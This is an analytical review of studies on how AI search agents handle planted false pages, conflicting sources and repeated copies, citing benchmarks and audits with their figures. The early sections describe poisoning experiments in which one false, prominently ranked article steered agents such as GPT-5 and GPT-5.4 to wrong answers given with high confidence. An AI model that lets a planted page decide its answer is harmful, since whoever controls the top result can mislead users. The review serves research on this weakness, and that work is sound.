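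The false article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1 to 18.2 percent. Accuracy also fell from 48.4 to 16.7 percent for o3, from 39.0 to 8.4 percent for o1, and from 27.2 to 3.8 percent for GPT-4o. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly in either condition, so their results can't show the false article's effect.

The agents did little extra checking when the false article was present, although the instructions told every agent to be sceptical and compare several sources. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls without the false article and 6.61 with it, out of a possible 100 rounds. On the question about the penalty, GPT-4o searched once, read the top article and answered 8.7 million dollars with a stated confidence of 90 percent. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the false figure. Across the test, stated confidence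 stayed high while accuracy fell sharply, so a user could not have spotted the wrong answers from the confidence ratings.

People did far better with the same search tool, scoring 98 percent without the false article and 93 percent with it. This shows little more than that the questions are answerable. The sample was 50 questions from one world, and Shah and Ozgur present it only as a check of that. The check must also have been more complicated than they describe, because 50 right-or-wrong answers can't produce a score of 93 percent. The participants knew that the world was synthetic and that some articles might be false, though the agents' instructions included a similar warning about unreliable sources.

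More importantly, the experiment compares a false article in first place with no false article at all, so it can't separate the effect of adding the article from the effect of ranking it first. GPT-5 might have scored 60 percent or 20 percent if the same article had come seventh. Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that models rely too heavily on the top result, and they suggest testing other ranks. The models are also several generations old. GPT-5 scored 65 percent without the false article, well below the human score, and a newer model that found the right answer more often might also be less likely to change it when shown a false article.

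### One false summary, wherever it ranks

Newer models failed in much the same way when nobody forced the false page to the top. *DRNOISE* (2026) contains 100 research tasks, each with one right answer that an agent has to work out from scattered records. In one task, the agent must find the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. To do this, it has to match codes to company names, check the certificates and compare scheduled arrivals with actual ones. Two separate sets of records lead to the answer, Brindle Components. In the second condition, the researchers add one short trade article that names Orison Fabrication instead, and the search engine ranks it like any other document.

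With the false article in the collection, Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy dropped from 96.3 to 26.0 percent and GPT-5.4's from 81.7 to 15.7 percent. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 88.7 to 1.0 percent, and MiMo v2.5 from 82.0 to 1.0 percent. Most of the new errors exactly matched the article's false answer. The four models switched to that answer on 73 to 98 percent of the tasks they had solved without the article.

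GPT-5.4 did not lack accurate evidence. In every one of its 100 runs with the false article, it retrieved at least one genuine record. But it stopped sooner, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete set of records in 16 runs instead of 45. A simple model in the paper shows how much damage early stopping can do. Suppose an agent that has seen the false answer needs *m* more searches to refute it, and before each one there is a probability *s* that it stops and accepts what it has. Its chance of ending with the false answer is then

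1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

With s = 0.2 and m = 5, that is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. A larger budget wouldn't help, because the agent stops before using up the budget it has. The formula describes a constructed case, and the researchers did not measure *s* for any real model. It also leaves out a failure the researchers found in the logs, in which the agent repeated the article's answer after retrieving records that contradicted it.

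The strongest evidence that searching was the weak point is that GPT-5.4 solved all 100 tasks when the researchers supplied all the original records, and 91 when they also included the false article. With search, it had solved 12 in the comparable run. This agrees with Xiao and Yu's result for supplied evidence, though the questions here were much harder. The model could reconcile the records with the article when it was given all of them, but it seldom gathered enough to do so when it had to search.

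Other variations show why the false article was so persuasive. Replacing one set of records with a report that directly stated the true answer raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 63. Presenting the false claim as an anonymous, hedged forum post raised the score to 35, while presenting it as an official audit report left the score at 12. GPT-5.4 evidently paid some attention to the type of source, but whether a document stated an answer directly mattered most.

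Instructions helped here too. A general reminder to verify the answer and keep searching raised the score from 12 to 28. Two more specific instructions, which warned that summaries may be wrong and told the agent to trust the underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64, but they come close to describing the trap. A user who doesn't know which kind of page is misleading could give only the general reminder, and on the web a summary is often more accurate than an agent's attempt to piece together raw records.

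*DRNOISE* does not establish whether rank matters, because the researchers did not control where the article appeared. It does show that a false page can decide the answer without being the first result. Some of the drop that Shah and Ozgur found may therefore be due to their article's content rather than its place at the top.

### What live services take from the top of the page

The experiments show what a misleading result can do, but not how heavily live services rely on the top results. The largest body of evidence on that concerns Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above its ordinary results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 Overviews, with about eight citations each.

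On average, 31.5 percent of the domains that an Overview cited also appeared in the top five ordinary results. The figure was 48.0 percent for the top ten and 70.2 percent for the whole first page, which held about 32 links. Each of the top five places adds about 6 percentage points to the overlap, each of the next five about 3, and each lower place about 1. So Overviews cite high-ranked sites more often, but they also cite sites that don't appear on the first page. These figures count websites, so a citation to a different article on the same site counts as a match. The overlap between individual pages is presumably lower.

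Results for medical questions are similar. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that Overviews cited 44.4 percent of the top five ordinary results, and that these shared pages made up about 27 percent of everything the Overviews cited. Other estimates are lower. Search Engine Journal reports the company BrightEdge's figure of about 17 percent for the top ten. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises an audit of 11,500 queries by Grossman and colleagues, in which Google Search, AI Overviews and the chatbot Gemini shared, on average, less than a fifth of their combined sources. These figures are not directly comparable, since some studies count domains and others count pages.

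Ranking could still influence the answer even when overlap is low. According to Search Engine Journal, Google can split one query into several related ones, and pages that appear repeatedly in those results may become the citations. A page missing from the user's results could therefore have ranked first for one of the related queries. A citation also doesn't show that the page shaped the answer, because research agents sometimes cite pages they never opened. These audits describe where citations come from, but they can't measure an order effect because none of them changed the order of the results to see whether the answer changed.

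Xu and colleagues also compared the credibility of the sources, and their findings help to explain why a model might learn to trust the top result. They used a score from 0 to 1 that combines ratings by experts and the public; the *New York Times* gets 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Where both could be scored, the top ordinary result averaged 0.777 and the Overview's sources 0.740. The Overviews' sources scored higher only when compared with more of the results page, averaging 0.728 against 0.618 for the full page. Many sites have no score, and about half of the queries were about sport. Still, the first result of an ordinary Google search tends to come from a fairly reliable site, whereas in the synthetic tests the researchers had chosen it to mislead.

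Chatbots that search the web also depend on rankings, though indirectly. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, explain that language models often receive ranked lists from a conventional search engine and may then reorder them. In their comparison of 1,901 news events, four chatbots returned a less diverse set of news sources than three search engines did. A chatbot can therefore reorder the search results and still draw on fewer outlets.

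### Chatbots and foreign propaganda

In August 2026, the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. They based the questions on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. For example, after Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot caught the falsehood (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

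Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above the search results did worse, so AI answers shouldn't all be treated alike. A summary that appears automatically may rest on less searching and reasoning than a chatbot's reply, but the test can't confirm that this is the reason.

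This result doesn't necessarily contradict GPT-5's collapse in the synthetic world, because the two tests pose different problems. In the NPR test, the testers put the falsehood in the question, where a chatbot could recognise it as a false premise, and they did not arrange for a false page to come first in the search results. Shah and Ozgur put the falsehood in a search result that appeared to answer a neutral question. The NPR test also had only thirty questions. Beating search engines is a modest standard for an agent that is supposed to weigh the links for the user, because a search engine that returns a list of links can't easily contradict a question.

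### What could explain the difference

The most plausible explanation is prior belief. A model that reads a claim that Ukraine bombed its own monastery already has information about the war and about Russian disinformation, even if the attack happened after its training. It has no such background on the Stellenbrook Symposium or Orison Fabrication. All three experiments used invented facts, which removed one of the main ways a reader notices that something is wrong. If this explanation is right, agents should be most vulnerable on new or obscure topics, where people also have the most reason to search. None of the experiments tested this explanation by comparing familiar topics with unfamiliar ones.

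When a rumour is circulating, news organisations and fact-checkers also publish articles that directly rebut it, so an agent that searches for the rumour will probably find one. In *DRNOISE* there was no such article, and the only document that answered the question outright was wrong. Adding a direct statement of the truth raised GPT-5.4's score about fivefold, which suggests that the lack of one accounts for much of its failure.

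Small call budgets explain part of Xiao and Yu's result. In an earlier version of their test, the software checked the three-call limit only once per turn, so an agent that made several calls at once could exceed it. Opus 5's order effect was 7 points in that version and 36 in the next, which enforced the limit on every call. Opus 5 may need only a few more calls to find the other documents. But most of the other models changed little between the two versions. Budgets also can't explain the results of the other experiments. Agents in the synthetic internets could take 100 rounds, but GPT-5 typically stopped after six or seven calls.

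The length of the documents matters less than one might expect. Models also failed severely on the synthetic internets, where articles were of normal length and gave several signs of which sites to trust. Their reliance on position is less surprising with a 17-word document, which offers no methods, dates or author to judge. Short documents may have made the supplied-evidence version too easy. Five of them total fewer than 100 words, and a model that can count three against two in a paragraph might lose track across five long reports.

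How often people plant false pages also affects what a test of a live service can detect. If a false article ranked first in a fraction *q* of GPT-5's searches, and the rest went as they did in the synthetic world, its accuracy would be 65.1 − 46.9*q* percent. At one search in a hundred, accuracy would be 64.6 percent, a loss of half a point, which is too small for a 30-question test to detect. A company or government that targets one question can still expect the full 46.9-point drop on that question. An agent could therefore do well on typical queries and still give whoever controls the top result a good chance of controlling the answer.

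To separate the effect of rank from the effect of content, a researcher would have to move the same false page from first place to fifth or tenth, let the agent search without a limit, and repeat this on familiar and unfamiliar topics. Xiao and Yu moved a document by only one place under a tight budget, Shah and Ozgur used only the top place, and *DRNOISE* left the rank to the search engine. Until someone runs that experiment, it is safer to say that a single prominent page can decide an agent's answer than to say that the first result does.

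## Sorting documents by the positions they take

Once an agent has its documents, it has to work out which of them agree. For the ten documents about a treatment, it would put seven under "it works" and three under "it doesn't", and note what each answer is based on. It needs those notes to spot the shared press release and the large trial later, when it corrects the raw count.

Grouping by answer also differs from grouping by topic or wording. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a summarising system that first groups claims using numerical representations of their meaning. These place "30 killed" and "47 killed" close together because both are death tolls. A second program therefore checks that two claims imply each other before the system merges them. Without that check, the share of merged pairs that belonged together fell from 90 to 71 percent.

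### Real and apparent contradictions

Different answers often don't conflict. To check for conflict, annotators for *DRAGged into Conflicts* considered whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers at once.

| Source of the difference | Example | How the answers fit together |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Pages put the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage at 35, 37 and 38 | The pages date from different times |
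| Definition | The world's biggest airport is King Fahd in Saudi Arabia, or Hartsfield-Jackson in Atlanta | One covers the most land, the other handles the most passengers |
| Population | A treatment works in adults but not in children | Each result holds for its own group |
| Scope | Buses can beat cars where they have their own lanes, but driving is faster across the US | The answer depends on the city |

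Documents can give conflicting figures because some are out of date, which doesn't show that informed people disagree. A contradiction is real if it remains after a reader has allowed for date and all similar differences, as when good trials in similar patients give conflicting results on whether a painkiller beats a placebo.

Research papers make this harder to judge. In an example from *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026), one paper reports that a drug raises the level of a protein and another reports that the drug lowers it. Both could be right if the doses, tissues, time points or measurements differed. *BioDivergence* (2026), which labels claims in medical abstracts, counts two claims as a direct contradiction only if they remain incompatible under matched conditions. If an abstract names a difference that could explain the disagreement, the preferred label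 is "contextual contradiction". But two studies nearly always differ in some way, so a model that tends to reconcile findings could explain away almost any dispute by pointing to a difference that may not have caused it.

Models also find contradictions where there are none. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), a model given no definition of a contradiction found one in WhatsApp's privacy policy, which names an Irish company as the provider for European users and sends privacy questions to an American one. The model did not flag the pair when its instructions included a definition. Short extracts can also make sources appear to disagree. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", Google's snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles described different events in the company's history.

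In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, five models from 2024 and 2025 correctly identified the type of conflict between sources, or its absence, for 53 to 65 percent of queries. Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35 percent. The researchers also judged whether replies suited the type of conflict. When sources held opposing opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a suitable reply only 36.2 percent of the time, usually because it presented or heavily favored one view. Telling the model the type of conflict raised this to 87.9 percent, so it could describe a dispute fairly once it knew there was one. Having the model identify the type itself first raised the figure to 73.3 percent but lowered its score on queries without a conflict from 78.4 to 74.7, a familiar trade-off between false agreement and false balance.

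### ConfRAG

The most direct test of sorting is ConfRAG, introduced in *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, ACL 2026). It has 1,814 questions, each with an average of 9.58 retrieved documents averaging about 2,000 words. The researchers took questions from existing collections, had a language model write more, and looked for ones likely to attract conflicting answers. A model then extracted an answer and reasons from each page, grouped the pages by answer and marked whether the groups contradicted one another. The model found explicit contradictions in 57.2 percent of the questions. Because the researchers sought out controversial questions, this figure does not represent ordinary searches.

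In the test, each model received five of the pages and was told the correct number of groups. It had to put every page in exactly one group and give each group an answer and a list of reasons. Yuan and colleagues scored this output on three tasks.

Answer clustering measures whether the right pages are together:

NMI = 2 × I(U; V) / (H(U) + H(V))

U is the correct grouping and V is the model's. H measures how evenly a grouping spreads the pages, and I measures how much a page's place in one grouping reveals about its place in the other. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score 0.

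Answer coverage measures whether the model stated the correct answers. If M of its answers match correct ones, the score is M / √(number of model answers × number of correct answers). Reason coverage applies the same formula to the reasons within each matched pair of answers, then divides the sum of the results by the square root used for answer coverage. Reasons given for an unmatched answer therefore add nothing to the score.

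One of the questions is whether people with a cold should avoid dairy. Suppose four pages find no evidence for avoiding it and one recommends avoiding it, and a model wrongly groups one of the four with the dissenting page. The mutual information I is then 0.223, and the entropies H(U) and H(V) are 0.500 and 0.673, so the clustering score is 0.446 / 1.173, or 0.38. If one of the model's two answers matches one of the two correct answers, answer coverage is 1 / √(2 × 2), or 0.5. If the matched answer has four correct reasons and the model lists four, two of them right, that pair scores 2 / √(4 × 4), or 0.5, and reason coverage is 0.5 / 2, or 0.25.

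GPT-4.1 had the best overall clustering score, 0.466, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.459. Five volunteers sorted pages for 150 questions and averaged 0.691. GPT-4.1 scored 0.448 for answers and 0.157 for reasons, while the volunteers scored 0.510 and 0.275. The table shows how scores change as the number of correct groups rises from two to four.

| | Clustering, two groups | Invalid groupings, two → four groups | Answer coverage, two → four | Reason coverage, two → four |
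|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 16% → 48% | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.17 → 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.42 | 5% → 47% | 0.40 → 0.26 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.40 | 12% → 70% | 0.41 → 0.27 | 0.15 → 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 22% → 56% | 0.48 → 0.34 | 0.16 → 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.18 | 51% → 80% | 0.36 → 0.27 | 0.11 → 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 45% → 85% | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.08 → 0.06 |
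| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.13 | 66% → 80% | 0.33 → 0.23 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| Volunteers | 0.64 | 0% → 0% | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.30 → 0.25 |

An invalid grouping leaves out a page, uses one twice or includes one that doesn't exist. Yuan and colleagues conclude that such violations are not the main problem, but judging by their figures, violations seem to explain much of the gap in clustering. When five pages form four groups, only two pages belong together, and a model that pairs the wrong two still scores 0.79. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44 on these questions, which is possible only if its invalid groupings scored close to zero. On questions with three groups, it averaged 0.47 with 39 percent invalid, so its valid groupings averaged about 0.77, the same as the volunteers, though the valid ones may have come from easier questions. Still, a common violation was to put one page in two groups, and some web pages do give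 both answers.

The coverage scores have a different weakness, because software awards them by matching keywords. For the question of whether children are more susceptible to radiation from electronic devices, the keywords for "yes" include "children" and "radiation", which most "no" replies would also contain. This crude matching may also help explain why careful human readers scored only about 0.5.

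### Which answers conflict

A question can have several answers, only some of which conflict. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell readers which answers conflict. The researchers started from two fact-checking collections, one on climate and one on health, in which sentences are labelled as supporting or refuting a claim. They picked claims that had both kinds of sentence and retrieved the passage around each sentence. Two annotators then confirmed the conflict, wrote questions, listed the answers and marked every conflicting pair. The researchers used people for this because even the best models often reported conflicts that didn't exist. The finished dataset has 269 questions with a conflict and 408 without, with an average of 5.6 passages per question. A reviewer checked 40 of the questions and agreed with 92 percent of the conflicting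 pairs.

A model must write an ordinary reply that includes every answer and makes clear which ones conflict. If the passages name dogs, cats and ferrets as pets that can test positive for the COVID-19 virus, a list is enough. If one passage attributes 0.45°C of warming to greenhouse gases and another attributes 0.8°C, the reply should contrast them, though the two figures could be compatible if the passages covered different periods.

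Eight models reported between 37.8 percent (GPT-4o) and 67.8 percent (o3) of the known conflicts. When they reported a conflict, they were right more than 80 percent of the time. Telling the models to look for conflicts raised every model's share by 7.5 to 27.6 points, bringing o3 to 84.4 percent. It helped least where conflicting and compatible answers were mixed, raising the average from 46.0 to 53.3 percent. Where all the answers conflicted, the average rose from 53.1 to 72.9 percent. On questions with no conflict, the instruction lowered answer quality by up to 5.5 points.

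Nachshoni and colleagues also read 160 replies that four models wrote without the instruction, and found errors in half. The most common error, at 42 percent, was giving only one of the answers. In 17 percent the model blended the answers into something more general, for instance by averaging numbers. The average of the two warming figures would be 0.625°C, which neither passage supports. In 13 percent the model invented information to settle the conflict, and in 5 percent it did not answer the question.

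### Checking a reply claim by claim

*ConflictScore* works in the other direction: it starts from a finished reply and looks for disputes that the reply passes over. A language model splits the reply into single claims, then compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. One score is the share of claims that are conflicted. The other takes the following ratio for each claim and averages it over the reply:

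contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better on both measures. Of the ten documents, seven support the claim "the treatment works" and three oppose it, so the claim is conflicted and its ratio is 0.3. The claim "Several reports say it works, but a large trial found no benefit" could escape the penalty, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. All documents also count equally, so four copies of a press release outweigh one trial.

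To check the labelling, the researchers assembled 2,293 claims with documents from earlier datasets. Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each correctly classified about 93 percent of them as conflicted or not. But most of these cases are easier than real disputes. Many of the conflicts came from deliberately altered passages, and many of the cases without conflict included random documents from other questions, which are easy to dismiss. On the portion drawn from real web disputes, the three models detected 94 to 98 percent of the conflicts but also reported conflicts in 14 to 29 percent of the 79 cases that had none. When the researchers inspected 50 errors, they attributed 28 to the dataset's labels. Another 11 involved pages that contradict themselves, such as one that suggests cats may read human emotions but concludes that no evidence shows they can.

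The researchers then had models write short reports from conflicting web pages. In GPT-5.4 Mini's reports, 51.3 percent of the claims were conflicted, and detailed instructions to hedge and attribute lowered the share only to 50.2 percent. Nachshoni and colleagues got much larger gains from a simpler instruction. The scoring may explain the difference, as the researchers themselves suggest. If a report attributes one view to source A and the opposite view to source B, the software may split this into two one-sided claims and count both as conflicted, although a reader would see a fair account of the dispute.

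Feeding the result back to the model improved its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Each question offered two answers, and the model had ten Google results to work from.

| Model | Accuracy with search results | With an added instruction to weigh the evidence | After conflict feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
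| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

For Gemini, the software flagged a conflict in 221 questions. On those questions, feedback corrected 37 of Gemini's 50 wrong answers and made 5 of its 171 right answers wrong. One of the four models switched to saying that chewing gum is illegal in Singapore because most of the retrieved pages said so. In fact, only importing and selling it are illegal. Feedback gave each model a second attempt, and the researchers did not test a second attempt without feedback, so some of the gain could come from trying again. The models chose between two answers, which doesn't show whether they would describe the dispute to a user.

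### PubMed, Google and Wikipedia

Where an agent searches can also change which positions it finds. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) searched for a claim and its negation on Wikipedia, Google and PubMed, an index of biomedical research. Five older models then judged the claim using the evidence from each source alone and from all three combined. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B.

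| Type of claim | Wikipedia | PubMed | Google | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research | 44.7% | 59.3% | 58.0% | 59.7% |
| Health news and advice | 35.3% | 32.4% | 55.9% | 55.7% |
| Mixed, often controversial | 34.0% | 27.3% | 44.4% | 57.4% |
| Political | 25.6% | 20.3% | 41.5% | 32.0% |

Extra sources are useful only if they contain something relevant. Combining the sources greatly improved results on controversial claims but worsened them on political ones, where all five models scored 9 to 12 points lower than with Google alone.

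The models were generally most confident when all three sources led to the same verdict, and least confident when each led to a different one. Biswas and Uzuner propose showing users these differences as a sign of disagreement, but different verdicts don't always mean that the sources disagree. PubMed, for example, contains little about politicians' speeches. The six labels for political claims run from "pants on fire" to "true" and include none for missing evidence, so a model with nothing relevant to read still has to pick one of them.

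Searching for the opposite of a claim usually raised accuracy slightly, though some of the generated opposites weren't opposites. For the claim that 5 percent of deaths around birth are due to low birth weight, the program produced "95 percent are not", which means the same thing. An agent that put pages supporting these two statements into opposing groups would report a dispute that doesn't exist.

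### Scores for newer models

The published scores for ConfRAG, *Consensus or Conflict?* and *DRAGged into Conflicts* come only from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they probably understate what current models can do. *ConflictRAG* (2026) also relied mainly on an older model, GPT-4o-mini, which did worst on conflicts of opinion, getting 60.4 percent correct compared with 73.8 percent for factual conflicts. The newer models in *ConflictScore* are mostly small and cheap.

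Zhao and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison, although their models judged other systems' answers instead of sorting documents. Each model had to identify the first check that an answer failed, using the same series of checks that the researchers had applied to Yuanbao's answers. GLM-5.3-Flash was right on 86.6 percent of 1,160 constructed cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 76.0 percent. Longer reasoning did not always improve accuracy, which fell from 30.1 to 21.9 percent for Gemma 4 31B.

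Training made a much larger difference. The score of a model with only 4 billion parameters rose from 38.3 to 83.9 percent after training on similar cases. The score for checking whether an answer attributes a disagreement to the right sources rose from 0.41 to 0.98 out of 1. The researchers built the training and test cases by the same method, so the gain may be smaller on disputes that arise naturally on the web.

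## Counting sources when some repeat each other

Suppose an agent correctly sorts the ten documents about a treatment into seven for yes and three for no. Four of the seven repeat one press release. How much those four should add to the agent's confidence depends on whether their authors had any evidence of their own.

### What a copy is worth

Suppose the treatment is as likely to work as not before anyone reads a page, and each source gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. A source then answers yes with probability 0.7 if the treatment works and 0.3 if it doesn't. Each yes multiplies the odds in the treatment's favour by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each no divides them by the same number. With y sources for yes, n for no and a probability p that a source is right:

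odds that the treatment works = prior odds × (p / (1 − p))ʸ⁻ⁿ

A tally of seven to three gives odds of (7/3)⁴, about 30 to 1, or a probability of 97 percent. If the four press-release pages count as one source, the tally is four to three and the odds are 7 to 3, or a probability of 70 percent, the same as a single source would give.

The formula holds only if all sources are equally reliable and their errors are independent. The large trial in the example makes equal reliability doubtful. Errors are independent if, once we know whether the treatment works, learning that one source is wrong doesn't change how likely the others are to be wrong. A copy is wrong whenever the original is, so its errors are completely dependent on the original's. Errors can also be dependent without copying, for instance if several research teams use the same faulty measuring device.

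The formula depends only on the difference between the number of sources on each side, so a split of 104 to 103 also gives 70 percent. But sources that are 70 percent reliable would almost never split so evenly, so a reader should doubt that reliability figure.

Many real sources are only partly independent. Suppose each of the three repeating pages had a 50 percent chance of copying the press release without checking it, and its author otherwise checked the claim with the usual 70 percent reliability. Such a page agrees with the release with probability 0.85 if the treatment works and 0.65 if it doesn't. Each repeat then multiplies the odds that the treatment works by about 1.31 instead of 2.33, and the final probability is 84 percent.

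Asking several models instead of one doesn't avoid the problem if they all read the same documents. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports a test in which three models from three companies read uniformly corrupted documents. Their agreement measured 0.96, and they were wrong 99 percent of the time.

### How GroupQA tests repetition

GroupQA, Naphade's dataset of yes-or-no questions and documents from Google results, can also test whether language models mistake repetition for agreement. GPT-4o wrote its 1,635 questions, which cover 95 topics. One asks whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each of the 15,058 documents is the paragraph of a web page that best matched the question, and the average length is 384 words. Naphade left out web addresses and publication dates so that the models would have to rely on the text.

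GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to agree on the labels, marked each document as affirmative, negative or neutral, and Naphade discarded the neutral ones. About 75 percent of the remaining documents got a "weak" rating for evidence strength, but Naphade thought these ratings were too subjective to use in the experiments.

When given all of a question's documents, the four main models agreed with the majority on 68 to 73 percent of questions. The documents changed a model's answer on only 10.4 to 21.5 percent of questions, which makes it more likely that much of this agreement came from memory rather than counting.

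The repetition experiment used a random subset of 200 questions. Naphade gave each model only documents that opposed its prior belief, increasing the number up to ten. In one condition the documents were separate web pages, and in the other a GPT-4o model had paraphrased a single page to produce them.

| Model | Changed its answer, separate pages | Changed its answer, paraphrases | Average number needed, separate pages | Average number needed, paraphrases |
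|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

All four models changed their answers more often when they read paraphrases, although every paraphrase after the first should add nothing according to the formula above. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer after hearing it repeatedly.

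The last two columns cover only the cases in which a model changed its answer. Llama's average of 1.27 pages means that at least 73 percent of its changes came after a single page. Repetition can have mattered only for questions where one opposing page was not enough.

### What else could explain the result

The models may have received more text in one condition than in the other. GroupQA has about 4.6 documents per side for each question, while GPT-4o can write as many paraphrases as a test needs. If the paraphrased sets had ten items and the sets of separate pages had only four or five, some of the extra changes would come from the longer input.

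The averages in the table are consistent with this. Suppose that, on the questions where separate pages changed DeepSeek's answer, it took no more paraphrases than pages to change it. The additional changes would then have come after 5.7 paraphrases on average, and most questions had fewer separate pages than that. The same calculation gives 5.3 for Llama, 6.5 for Gemini and 8.4 for Qwen.

Rewriting is another possible cause, since GPT-4o may have sharpened the argument or dropped its qualifications. But with only one or two documents in the input, separate pages changed Llama's answer more often than paraphrases did, which would be odd if each paraphrase were more persuasive than an ordinary page. A fairer comparison would also have GPT-4o rewrite each separate page once.

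Some of the separate pages may also repeat a shared source, since Naphade filtered out near-duplicate questions but doesn't describe doing the same for documents. This would make the two conditions more alike and hide part of any real effect.

With about 200 questions, the gaps of six or seven points for Qwen and Llama could be due to chance. All four models moved in the same direction, which strengthens the result, but they used the same collection, so their results aren't independent. The models are also small or old by current standards. The documents had no names or dates, so a model could recognise a repeat only from its content, whereas a search agent can usually see who published a page and when.

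### When both sides are present

Searches often return pages on both sides, as in the treatment example. Naphade tested this by giving each model one supporting and one opposing document before adding more. The models changed their answers less often, and needed more documents to do so. For Llama, the effect of additional paraphrases shrank faster than that of additional separate pages, as it should. In some settings, some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases than to separate pages. Copies are therefore likely to mislead models most when a search has found only one side.

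In these balanced sets, Llama was 3.5 percent more likely to keep its prior belief when the document supporting that belief came first. This effect was much smaller than the one most agents showed when they had to search for themselves.

The models detected conflicts between documents about 90 percent of the time, but they assigned only about 76 percent of documents to the correct side. If errors are equally common on both sides, a seven-to-three split would look on average like six to four, even if none of the documents were copies.

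A user also cannot reliably find out what decided an answer by asking the model. Naphade asked Llama which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each one in turn to check. The model named the right document on 26 percent of 200 questions, compared with roughly 11 percent for a random guess among nine. Repetition makes this test stricter, because removing one of four similar documents leaves three, and each can seem unimportant even if their shared claim decided the answer.

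Step-by-step reasoning changed the probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point on average. But Naphade asked for the reasoning only after the model had answered, so this result is weak evidence about models that reason first, as most leading models now do.

### Do larger models ignore the evidence?

Naphade also reports that larger models respond less to documents. The measure, called plasticity, is the average size of the change in the probability of "yes", whichever direction it goes:

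PL = (1/n) × Σ |P(yes, with documents) − P(yes, without documents)|

The paper reports a plasticity of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, a tenfold difference. It also fits the curve 0.180 × N⁻⁰·⁰⁹⁷ to ten Llama and Qwen models, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.12 at 70 billion parameters, sixteen times the figure reported for Llama, and 0.15 at 8 billion. On the curve, the larger model's plasticity is only about a fifth lower than the smaller model's.

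The two small figures probably come from averaging the changes with their signs, so that rises and falls cancel out. With the documents in the input, the mean probability of "yes" rose by 0.007 for Llama and 0.078 for DeepSeek, nearly the same as the reported plasticities. If the probability rose by 0.3 on half the questions and fell by 0.3 on the other half, the net change would be zero even though the probability had changed on every question.

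The counts of changed answers don't show a tenfold gap either. Llama changed its answer on 12.1 percent of questions and DeepSeek on 17.1 percent, while Qwen3-32B, which is less than half Llama's size, changed the fewest at 10.4 percent. The curve is based on 100 questions and explains less than half of the variation between models. Larger models may be slightly less likely to change their answers, but this evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

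### Whether models can count at all

An agent that recognises every copy must still count the remaining sources. Ten documents should be easy to count, but a long investigation can involve hundreds, and models often miscount over long inputs.

*Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs* (Maekawa, Iso and Bhutani, 2024) introduced HoloBench, a test that turns database rows into sentences. Its questions have answers that a database query can check, such as how many different instructors a college has. Counting distinct instructors is much like counting distinct origins among sources, since the same name can appear many times.

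The inputs ranged from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 66.2 percent on the shortest inputs. On the longest, it scored 53.0 percent when the amount of relevant text stayed at 2,000 tokens and 48.2 percent when half of the input was relevant. Llama 3.1 405B's score fell from 64.0 percent to 44.8 and 30.2 percent under the same two conditions. Adding relevant text to combine therefore lowered scores more than adding padding did.

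As inputs grew, performance dropped especially on questions that required totals. On one question about airports, GPT-4o gave a correct list and answer at 4,000 tokens. At 8,000 it named the right airports but miscounted them, and at 64,000 it gave no list and answered wrongly. These scores only cover the period up to early 2025.

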